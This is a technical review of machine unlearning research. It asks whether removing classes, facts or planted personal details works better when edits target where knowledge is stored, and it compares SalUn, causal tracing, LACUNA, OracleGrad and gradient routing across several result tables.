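On CIFAR-10, the removed class was about equally easy to recover no matter which weights the training could change, and much easier to recover than after retraining. Habbati and colleagues checked the first result with an equivalence test, using a margin of 5 points fixed in advance, and all three pairs passed. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, since a small study can miss a real one.

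The CIFAR-100 column is less informative. Results varied too much between classes for the test to establish either a difference or equivalence, and even an untrained network scored nearly as high as the others. The evidence from CIFAR-100 comes instead from a linear probe trained on the model's features, which recognised about 93% of the removed class in all three versions, with differences of at most 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised about 98%.

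On the retrained models, which had never seen the removed class, the same kind of probe reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. Most of what the probe recovers is therefore general visual knowledge, and only the 5 or 6 points above this baseline are a sign of incomplete removal.

### Why the choice of weights made no difference

Habbati and colleagues partly attribute the result to where the gradient is concentrated. The last two of the network's four stages and its output layer hold about 92% of the squared gradient for the forget set on CIFAR-10, and about 81% on CIFAR-100. In their view, any mask therefore directs most of the change into the same late part of the network.

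But the last stage and the output layer contain about 75% of ResNet-18's weights and, on CIFAR-10, about 83% of the squared gradient, so the gradient is only slightly more concentrated there than the weights are. A random mask would also select about three-quarters of its weights from these layers, which may be enough to explain why it behaves like SalUn's mask.

They also argue that SalUn selects largely the same weights whatever the class, but their figures support only the weaker claim that its score picks up little that is specific to the class. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes have about 57% of their weights in common, compared with 50% for two random halves, and they share no more with each other than with masks computed from the retained pictures. These fairly different masks all gave the same result, which makes it harder to believe that any particular half of the weights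 holds the class.

To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the last stage and the output layer and trained only roughly the first quarter of the weights. This should have failed if forgetting depended on changes in the late layers, but accuracy on the removed class still fell to between 0% and 4%. A linear probe still recognised the class about as well as it did with SalUn's mask. They accept that this contradicts part of their account.

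The early mask had a distinctive effect only on prototype recovery, which on CIFAR-100 was 59.0%, close to the original model's 67.9% and far above the 25.5% with SalUn's mask. The choice of layers to train can therefore affect how the model arranges its features, even if the choice of individual weights within those layers makes little difference. Khan and colleagues also found a difference between layers in their experiment with half-models, where the lower layers of one specialist accounted for nearly all of its gain.

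These results come from one small network, two datasets of tiny images and the removal of whole classes. Most of the masks covered half the weights. Habbati and colleagues tested masks covering 10% to 70% of the weights on only three classes, and even the smallest was a thousand times larger than the regions that Panigrahi and colleagues grafted. The experiments did not include language models or image generators, so they do not explain why a random mask produced poor images in SalUn's own experiments. A mask may still limit side effects or save computation, but the ablation leaves little reason to think that SalUn's mask finds where a class is stored.

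### A class can vanish from the answers and stay in the features

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, compared more unlearning methods with a similar probe. The next table gives the probe's accuracy (%) on the removed classes. After unlearning, the models' own accuracy on these classes was at most 3.4%.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | TinyImageNet, 20 classes |
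| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random relabelling, no mask | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that a probe can restore nearly the original accuracy, but the results are more mixed when SalUn is compared with retraining. The probe recovered 15 points more accuracy from the SalUn model than from the retrained model on CIFAR-10, and 26 points more on TinyImageNet, which is good evidence that SalUn suppressed knowledge rather than removing it. For a single CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model scored higher than SalUn, so the probe shows no leftover knowledge in that case.

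SalUn and random relabelling without a mask also differ by at most 2.4 points in every column. This agrees with the ablation, although Gao and colleagues were not testing the mask.

Gao and colleagues trace the gap between answers and features to the last layer. This layer has one list of weights per class, and the model assigns a picture to the class whose list best matches the picture's features. In a well-trained classifier, each list points in nearly the same direction as the average features of its class. Unlearning turns the removed class's list away from that class's features but leaves the features clustered together. When the unlearning methods could change only the last layer, the models' answers were about as good as when they could change the whole network.

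Their remedy is to hold each class's list fixed at the average features of that class during unlearning, so that training has to change the features and can't just turn the list away from them. This lowered the probe's accuracy on the removed classes while the models stayed accurate on the others. Habbati and colleagues similarly argue from their own experiments that erasing a class requires a different loss, because changing which weights were updated was not enough.

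### Where a fact appears to be stored

Language models provide another test of whether location matters, because a single fact is a much narrower target than a class or a skill. Causal tracing is a popular method for locating facts. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns a probability of 92% to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original hidden features in a few layers at a time and checks how much of the probability returns. If restoring the features in certain layers brings back the answer, those layers seem to carry the fact.

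Researchers had used such results to decide which layers to edit. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes one feed-forward matrix, by default in layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether editing a fact works better in the layers where tracing finds it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to replace the correct answer with a false one, repeating the edit in nine different layers. They measured success as

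rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, achieves half of the possible increase and scores 0.5.

The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers, although it should be positive if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers such as 16 to 20, well outside the range that editing methods normally use, yet edits at layer 6 still worked.

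This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, and it explained the most for an artificial task they had designed to resemble tracing.

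They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. A change in one layer can then override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, but that may not be the best place to edit it.

The results concern whole layers and short factual statements in models of up to 6 billion weights, and they cover only what the model answers. An edit that makes GPT-J name the wrong city may leave the correct one stored in its weights, so a location that doesn't help predict whether an edit will succeed could still matter for erasure.

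### Editing the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) also find causal tracing a poor guide to which parts of a model to edit. In their experiments, edits to the parts it selected often did no better than edits to the whole model. They argue that tracing tends to select the parts that turn a known fact into an answer, which have the most direct effect on the output. Changing those parts leaves the fact in the model, where a question in another form may still retrieve it.

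They therefore looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. Their main dataset contains 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. They trained a probe to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden features after each layer and looked for the layers where its accuracy rises steeply. In these layers, the model presumably adds the sport to its internal description of the athlete. More varied facts have no short list of answers for a probe to choose from, so for these they first found the parts of the model that produce the answer and then the feed-forward layers that supply input to those parts.

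Guo and colleagues edited three language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They trained only selected parts of each model, and included facts the models should keep and general text in the training to limit side effects. Every method had the same number of trainable weights, except the comparisons that trained the whole model or all its feed-forward layers.

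Many edits looked successful when the researchers asked about the athletes in the original format. With multiple-choice questions, only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully, and models edited this way gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with any other method. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

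The hidden features fit this explanation. A probe on the early layers still found the athletes' true sports almost every time after edits guided by tracing, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers. The new sport also appeared earlier in the network after the lookup-layer edits.

Random feed-forward layers did worse than the lookup layers, which is some of the better evidence that location can matter. This result is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found, because they chose the location differently and used a weaker standard of success. Guo and colleagues varied whole layers with a known function, while the SalUn ablation varied individual weights across the whole network.

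The advantage did not appear in every test. When Guo and colleagues edited the facts so that every athlete in one sport played golf instead, most ways of choosing the weights performed about equally well, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Relearning half of the more varied facts restored hardly any of the rest under any method, so the relearning test did not distinguish between the methods.

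The approach is also hard to use, because finding the lookup layers took manual analysis and a theory of how language models recall facts. No comparable theory exists for most skills, and the selected layers are far larger than a region of a few thousand weights.

### Two ways to retrieve a newly learned fact

Even a well-chosen lookup region may not be the only source of a fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* examines this for facts from fine-tuning. Ordinary grafting creates one model with a fixed mask. The dynamic version lets the mask depend on which word the model is processing, so that component c at position t uses

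θ_c(t) = θ_pre,c if γ_c(t) = 0, and θ_ft,c if γ_c(t) = 1

For example, the model can use its fine-tuned weights to process an actor's name and its pretrained weights to process the rest of the sentence.

The experiments fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors starred together in which films, then tested them on completing sentences about those facts. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name was enough to retrieve the co-star. The model had attached the new information to the name, and the original weights could carry it to the answer. In other cases, using the fine-tuned weights only at the last word before the answer was enough. There, the model recalled the co-star even though its internal representation of the first actor contained nothing new. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places restored nearly all of the fine-tuned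 performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

In Gemma and Llama 3, recall at the last word depended mainly on the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers and on the attention mechanism's output matrices. It also required the model to have learned the form of the task, though not necessarily the particular fact. Recall was much weaker in the older models, GPT2-XL and Pythia. Both routes were weaker when the experiment used Wikipedia articles about 20 real films, though together they came close to full performance.

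If either route alone can produce the fact, the model doesn't need the other, just as with the weights *a* and *b*. A fixed mask that removes the fact therefore has to cover the weights behind both routes. The method of Guo and colleagues edits only the lookup layers, so it may work less well on fine-tuned facts. They tested it on facts from pretraining, which the model may store differently.

A fixed mask also applies at every word position. The same matrix might retrieve an unwanted fact at one position and do something useful at another, and changing its weights affects both. The dynamic mask avoids this by keeping both sets of weights and switching between them while the model runs, so it is useful for analysis but can't remove a fact from weights that a developer intends to publish.

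### Editing weight components instead of single weights

A mask over single weights can also make a simple change look complicated. ROME, for instance, edits a weight matrix by adding the product of a column and a row. If the column is (1, 2) and the row is (3, 1), the edit adds 3 and 1 to the weights in the first row of the matrix, and 6 and 2 to those in the second. The column and row fully describe the change, but it alters every weight, so a mask that selected only a few weights would capture only part of it.

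Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of such products:

W = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

Each term is a component, with a column u, a row v and a strength σ. An editor could weaken or delete one component instead of resetting selected weights. In early work of this kind on language models, Millidge and Black (2022) found that many components corresponded to recognisable groups of related words, and that deleting a component mainly affected the model's predictions for words related to it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* mentions such techniques as a possible next step for studying the parts involved in recall, but doesn't try them.

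Using components could solve the problem of a skill that is simple in form but spread over many weights. Components alone wouldn't stop a model from reaching the same answer by another route, since a fact may depend on components in more than one layer.

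## Tests in which the location of the knowledge is known

When editing a selected region works no better than editing a random one, as happened with SalUn's mask, the method may have selected the wrong weights, and a better method could still find the right ones. Or there may be no single right set, because training can make a model forget through many different sets of weights. Ordinary unlearning experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows where the model stored the knowledge.

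A successful edit is also ambiguous evidence of where knowledge was stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, point out that editing by gradient descent could succeed without good localisation. Training may produce the desired answers by changing weights that had little to do with the original knowledge.

*LACUNA* points out that it is circular to settle the location with a trusted localisation method and then score other methods against it. A high score would show only that two methods agree. Two methods that both rank weights by gradient size will tend to agree even if gradient size has nothing to do with where a model stores its knowledge.

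In a known-location test, researchers avoid circular reasoning by choosing a set of weights before teaching the model new facts. They then update only those weights as the model learns the facts. Afterwards, they can check whether a localisation method finds the chosen weights, and whether unlearning works better when applied to them than to other weights.

### Finding planted sentences

Chang and colleagues built an early test of this kind using the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks. For each input, neuron i takes a value m_i and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights v_i, called its value vector. The block's output is the sum

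m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + …

so training can add a fact by changing some of the value vectors. Chang and colleagues used an existing set of 156 sentences, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as a new variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% of the value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence.

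In Pythia-6.9B, the best localisation method, Hard Concrete, found 37% of the planted vectors when it selected 1% of the neurons in each layer, and 76% when it selected 5%. Random selection would find 1% and 5%. Hard Concrete learns a nearly binary mask that keeps the loss on the sentence low, much like the search for a graft. A simpler method, which ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to the sentence, found 8% and 27%.

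Localisation methods can therefore find at least part of the planted knowledge. Finding it helps with unlearning only if editing the weights that hold the knowledge works better than editing other weights, and Chang and colleagues did not use their models with planted knowledge to test that.

### Random regions against WAGLE and MemFlex

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this. They tried to make two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

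Unlearning usually trades forgetting against retention, so a comparison at one arbitrary stopping point can favour either method. Lee and colleagues therefore blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 proportions and measured both quantities for every blend. Their main measure is extraction strength, which is high if the model needs only a little of an answer to complete the rest. If it can finish a ten-word answer after the first three words, the strength is 0.7. They plotted forgetting against retention and used the area under the curve to summarise the trade-off, with higher values being better. They also scored how well the model had forgotten when its general usefulness had dropped to 95% of the original. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

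They began with models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, in which the location of the knowledge is unknown. They applied negative preference optimisation to 10% of the value vectors, chosen at random or by one of three localisation methods. "Activations" is the simple ranking that Chang and colleagues had tested, while WAGLE and MemFlex use gradients on both the forget set and the retain set.

| Region | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Llama-3.1-8B: forgetting at 95% | OLMo2-7B: area | OLMo2-7B: forgetting at 95% |
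| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

The random regions did better on every measure. This comparison is slightly unfair to WAGLE, which normally selects most of the individual weights instead of a tenth of the value vectors, so Lee and colleagues repeated it with WAGLE's original procedure on 80% of the weights. The areas were almost the same (0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for random weights), and the random weights still gave better forgetting at the 95% point. In two other variations, one with a smaller region and one with a different unlearning method, WAGLE's area was larger by 0.005, but its forgetting at the 95% point was again worse. These results make it more likely that WAGLE's large gains on hazardous knowledge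 came mostly from freezing some weights, regardless of which ones.

Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model had forgotten nearly everything. The regions chosen by the localisation methods WAGLE and Activations needed only a sixth of the rate that random regions needed. These methods probably pick weights that strongly influence the answers to be forgotten, but the same weights seem to strongly affect other answers too.

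### Unlearning where the facts were planted

WAGLE and MemFlex may have selected the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which the location of the knowledge was known. They first fine-tuned all of the model's weights on the retain set, producing a model θ_r that had not been trained on the forget set. They then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set. The resulting model differs from θ_r only in those vectors, so whatever it learned about the forget set depends on changes to them.

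They then unlearned the forget set starting from the same model each time, changing either only the planted region or only a random 10% that didn't overlap with it. They did this with four unlearning methods and five random seeds. Weighted gradient ascent makes the correct answers less likely, concentrating on words the model is confident about. Direct preference optimisation is like negative preference optimisation but also trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". Representation misdirection pushes the model's hidden features in a random direction. The table shows the area under the curve, with p-values for the difference between the regions.

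| Method | Llama: planted region | Llama: other region | p | OLMo2: planted region | OLMo2: other region | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 |

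Knowing the right region gave no visible advantage. Across both measures, the planted region did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. A further test on invented personal records from another dataset gave areas of 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the other (p = 0.44).

High p-values don't prove that the regions are equally good, and Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalence test like the one in the SalUn ablation. But the average gap in area between paired runs was never more than 0.018, so any advantage on this measure must be small. The second measure varied more between runs, by nearly 2 points in the worst case, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

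Lee and colleagues also checked whether these unlearning methods gave too indirect a signal to benefit from the right location. They trained the output of each feed-forward block in Llama to match the corresponding output in θ_r. Changing the other region still reproduced the outputs about as well as changing the planted one.

This is possible because a feed-forward block adds up its value vectors, so a change to one can cancel a change to another. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on a question about an invented author, and their value vectors are single numbers that start at 0. Planting the fact raises the first vector to 1, so the block's output becomes 1. Unlearning in the other region lowers the second vector to −1, which brings the output back to 0. On this question, the block now behaves as if the model had never learned the fact, although the first vector is still 1.

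The result applies to unlearning by training. Someone who had θ_r could copy its values into the planted region and recover exactly the model that never learned the facts, without any data. Copying θ_r's values into the other region would do nothing, since the two models are identical there. The choice of region can therefore determine whether copying weights from the right earlier checkpoint works, even when it hardly affects unlearning by training.

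### Personal details in scattered weights

*LACUNA*, from July 2026, plants knowledge in individual weights and on a much larger scale. It uses personal details of 1,200 invented people and two open models, OLMo2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo3 with 7 billion. The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.

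They then continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. A document about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Accuracy on general tests stayed close to that of the original models. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so the forget mask covers 15% of the eligible weights and the retained people have a separate 15%. The final test covers four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number). For each kind, it has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, all of whose details the model could reproduce.

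To measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, *LACUNA* scores every weight by how much the method changed it, or by how far the method reversed the change from planting. The localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside it. If two weights inside the mask changed by 0.5 and 0.2 and two outside changed by 0.3 and 0.1, the inside weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so the localisation score is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable one for each method.

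The tests covered three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimisation that can change any weight. MemFlex selects modules by their gradients. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits feed-forward matrices in the early and middle layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. On email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 and SimNPO scored 0.515. Across all four kinds of detail and both models, none scored above 0.516.

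This result is weaker evidence against AlphaEdit and MemFlex than it appears. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every large module outside the last two layers contains about the same share of them, and no choice of modules could raise the score much. The methods could still have scored well by changing the planted weights more than the other weights in the chosen modules, but the researchers checked this and found no improvement. The scores show that existing unlearning methods don't concentrate on the planted weights, but not that MemFlex would fail to find knowledge stored in particular modules.

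### What a method achieves with the true mask

The researchers also built OracleGrad, which receives the true forget mask and can change only the weights inside it. It uses gradient difference, which trains on both the forget set and the retain set. The restriction almost guarantees its localisation score of 0.915, so its unlearning results are more interesting. The table shows the results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns give the percentage of each answer that the model still reproduced, and the MMLU columns give the change in points on the general exam.

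| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: retain | 1B: MMLU | 7B: forget | 7B: retain | 7B: MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad removed almost all knowledge of the addresses and did little harm elsewhere. The MMLU scores are better evidence of this than the retain scores, because OracleGrad's training included retained people's details. SimNPO also kept a perfect retain score, yet it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 29 points. Across all four kinds of detail, SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

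Phone numbers are an exception. After unlearning with OracleGrad, the smaller model still reproduced 6.3% of the content of the answers and the larger one 11.0%, compared with 1.7% and 1.1% after SimNPO. MemFlex also removed phone numbers slightly better than OracleGrad in both models.

### Which details came back

The researchers then checked whether a little training would bring the details back. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, whom the model had memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They asked each model for the forgotten details 200 times per person and counted how many of the 100 people's details appeared at least once.

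For email addresses, this recovered much of the forget set after MemFlex or AlphaEdit, less after SimNPO and the least after OracleGrad. So unlearning in the true location was harder to reverse, which suggests that it erased more of the knowledge.

For the numerical details, however, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad despite a localisation score close to chance. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, and the researchers couldn't explain why. It also leaked much less than the smaller model overall, and they couldn't tell whether its knowledge was gone or the attack was too weak for a model of that size. The details that leaked after SimNPO and those that leaked after OracleGrad mostly belonged to the same people, so some facts may be hard to remove wherever the edit is made.

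In two hundred attempts, a model could also get some details right by chance, such as a birth city or an email address based on the person's name, though practically never a driver's licence number. Running the same test on a model not trained on these people's details would show how much of the leakage is guessing.

*LACUNA* also omits a more important comparison, gradient difference with a random mask of the same size. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss and in the number and location of the weights it may change, so the results don't show how much of its success is due to the location.

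### Why the two tests disagree

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the true location of the knowledge, while *LACUNA* found a large one. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain this, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the explanations below are inferred from how the experiments worked.

The results may differ partly because *LACUNA* didn't test a random mask. Lee and colleagues compared the planted region with another region of the same size under the same method, while *LACUNA* compared a method that had the true mask with quite different methods that didn't. A random mask might have protected general knowledge about as well as the true one did.

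The other knowledge stored in the region probably matters more. Lee and colleagues let the retain set change all the weights, so the planted region and the other region both contributed to the retained answers. An edit to either could damage those answers, so restricting the edit to the planted region did not specially protect them. In *LACUNA*, the people whose details were to be kept had their own weights, which OracleGrad could not change. The true mask therefore both located the unwanted details and protected the others. An ordinary model would rarely have such a clean division.

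The measures of success also differ. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention but did not test relearning. In the example with two neurons, cancelling the fact in the second vector gives the same output as erasing it from the first, so their kind of test might not distinguish the two. But if further training moved the second vector back towards 0, the fact would return. The two results are compatible if training can hide a fact by changing weights almost anywhere but can erase it only by changing the weights that store it. *LACUNA*'s results on email addresses fit this explanation, but its results on numbers give it little support.

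The unit of localisation may also matter. A value vector is everything that one neuron adds to the output, and a large set of other neurons can probably compensate for it. *LACUNA*'s masks select single weights throughout the attention and feed-forward layers, and changes to these may be harder to cancel from outside the mask. But a random scattered mask would contain weights from the same neurons and attention heads, which might make the changes easier to cancel. An experiment would be needed to determine which effect is stronger.

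Finally, the methods use different data. The unlearning losses in Lee and colleagues' experiments use only the forget set, whereas OracleGrad also trains on the retain set, so it can repair side effects during training. This difference may explain part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, but not why OracleGrad beat SimNPO and MemFlex, which also had retained examples in *LACUNA*. The most encouraging result for precise unlearning therefore depends on having data. OracleGrad needs the details to forget, other details to keep and a mask that only the people who planted the knowledge have.

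### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested more directly whether the best place to remove a fact is where it is stored. They planted invented facts in either the ordinary weights of Qwen2.5-7B or a LoRA add-on. A localisation score separated the two cases almost perfectly (0.981, where chance is again 0.5). For each of 36 facts, they then ran negative preference optimisation in both places, training about 6 million weights each time.

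Editing the LoRA add-on gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The place that stored the fact was the better place to edit for only 17 of them. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the paired design suggests, LoRA would be the true location only about half the time, so a figure near 18 is expected when editing LoRA is nearly always better. The experiment therefore shows less about storage than about LoRA, which was easier to unlearn through wherever the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues had found something similar with ROME, where the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than causal tracing did.

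Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing value vectors, using a score that rewards forgetting and subtracts side effects. On questions derived from TOFU, randomly chosen vectors again beat those chosen by WAGLE and MemFlex. On *LACUNA*'s 7B model, both methods beat random choice. With negative preference optimisation, WAGLE scored 6.25 and MemFlex 6.37, against 5.11 for random choice. With SimNPO, random choice came last of the ten.

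This apparent success for localisation can't come from finding the planted weights, because *LACUNA* scattered them evenly. Outside the last two layers, about 15% of the weights in every value vector belong to the forget mask, so no selection of whole vectors can capture many more of them than a random selection would. WAGLE and MemFlex must have found vectors that were better to edit for some other reason, such as a stronger effect on the unwanted answers or a weaker effect on everything else.

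Even that advantage depended on the unlearning loss. On the same model and facts, one causal method ranked first of the ten with negative preference optimisation and eighth with SimNPO. A mask that suits one loss may therefore be a poor choice for another, which suggests that the mask does not simply mark where the knowledge is. Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by predicting how the actual update will affect the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. In their TOFU-based comparison, this beat WAGLE by 0.13 and 0.29 under the two unlearning losses, but beat random vectors by only 0.003 and 0.002.

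### Does planted knowledge behave like ordinary knowledge?

These tests are informative about other models only if knowledge forced into chosen weights behaves like knowledge learned freely. Two results suggest that the difference may be modest. Lee and colleagues chose regions containing 10% of the weights because the model then learned the forget set about as well as it did with all weights trainable. In *LACUNA*, a classifier trained to detect the effects of masked training from the weights scored 0.485, barely above the 0.438 for guessing.

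Chang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that results on planted text predict something about ordinary text. Alongside their planted sentences, they collected passages that language models had memorised during ordinary pretraining, such as famous quotations and software licences. Nobody knows where the models store these passages, so the researchers switched off the neurons that each localisation method selected and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. Switching off neurons gives a method much less freedom than training does, so a success is better evidence that the method selected the right neurons. The methods ranked in the same order on this test as on the planted sentences.

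But the ordinary passages shared neurons with one another. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 58% of the target passage on average, but also damaged its memory of other passages. In *LACUNA*, documents about the people to forget and documents about the people to retain train separate weights. Ordinary knowledge is probably more mixed than this, which would make even a perfect mask less useful.

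Some concepts that a model learned by itself seem to be stored in identifiable weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified weight vectors for hundreds of concrete concepts in two open language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly damaging them removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. Although a localisation method selected the vectors, the effect of damaging them is separate evidence that the model depends on them. The collection includes only concepts for which the search found a clear vector, so it can't show how much of a model's knowledge is stored this way.

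Planting knowledge can also change how a model represents related knowledge. When Wybitul and colleagues steered biology articles into reserved weights, the models' features for medicine and chemistry also moved away from those for unrelated subjects, although the training had treated all of these articles alike. The features for biology moved three to four times as far. The researchers suspect that the reserved weights had absorbed biology from articles with other labels. A model with planted knowledge may therefore be organised in a way that makes unlearning easier than in an ordinary model.

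*LACUNA*'s models did not memorise the personal details to a usable degree when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, so the masks cover 5%. That is 500 times the share in the RoBERTa-base grafts, but the tasks are very different. A phone number is arbitrary and the model has to store all of it, whereas a small graft for sentiment can rely on language ability already in the pretrained network. A skill may also be harder to confine than a phone number, because parts of it existed before fine-tuning and serve other purposes. All of these known-location tests planted facts or sentences, and none planted a skill and then tried to remove it.

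## Training a model so that a skill sits in known weights

*LACUNA* and similar tests put knowledge into known weights so that researchers can check unlearning methods. A developer could do the same with a skill to prepare for removing it later. If the skill can only enter weights that the developer has set aside, nobody has to search for it afterwards, and the developer can remove it by setting those weights to zero.

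### Gradient routing step by step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed a general way to do this. The developer labels the training examples that teach the unwanted skill and reserves some weights for them. During training, each example updates only the weights that its label allows:

θ ← θ − η(m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x))

This looks like the update for masked unlearning, except that the mask m(x) now depends on the training example x. Suppose a model has two weights, and the second is reserved for biology. A biology text with the gradient (0.4, 0.2) has the mask (0, 1), so it changes only the second weight. A history text has the mask (1, 1) and changes both. The model uses both weights to make predictions in either case, because the mask affects only what it learns. After training, the developer deletes the second weight. (Cloud and colleagues actually block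 the gradient at the outputs of chosen neurons, which has a similar but less precise effect.)

The first test used a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The researchers wanted it to forget the stories that mentioned trees or forests, which were a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from these stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's ability on tree stories than data filtering, which means training a model without the labelled stories. But the model also did worse on the other stories, especially when more text was routed. When every tree story was labelled, the removal was hardest to reverse with filtering.

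In a larger model of 700 million weights, they routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. To repair it, they needed some general text, on which they trained it for 32 steps. They then trained it on two virology documents to try to restore its knowledge of virology. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above on general text, so the removal was selective after the repair.

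### Practising without the reserved weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid the repair by training the model to work without the reserved weights. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats examples in three ways.

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be removed | All | Reserved weights |
| To be kept | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
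| None | All | All |

They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They compared this model with one trained without the biology articles, and with another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table shows the percentage less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, which should be high for biology and low for everything else.

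| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Leave out biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Leave out biology and related subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 |

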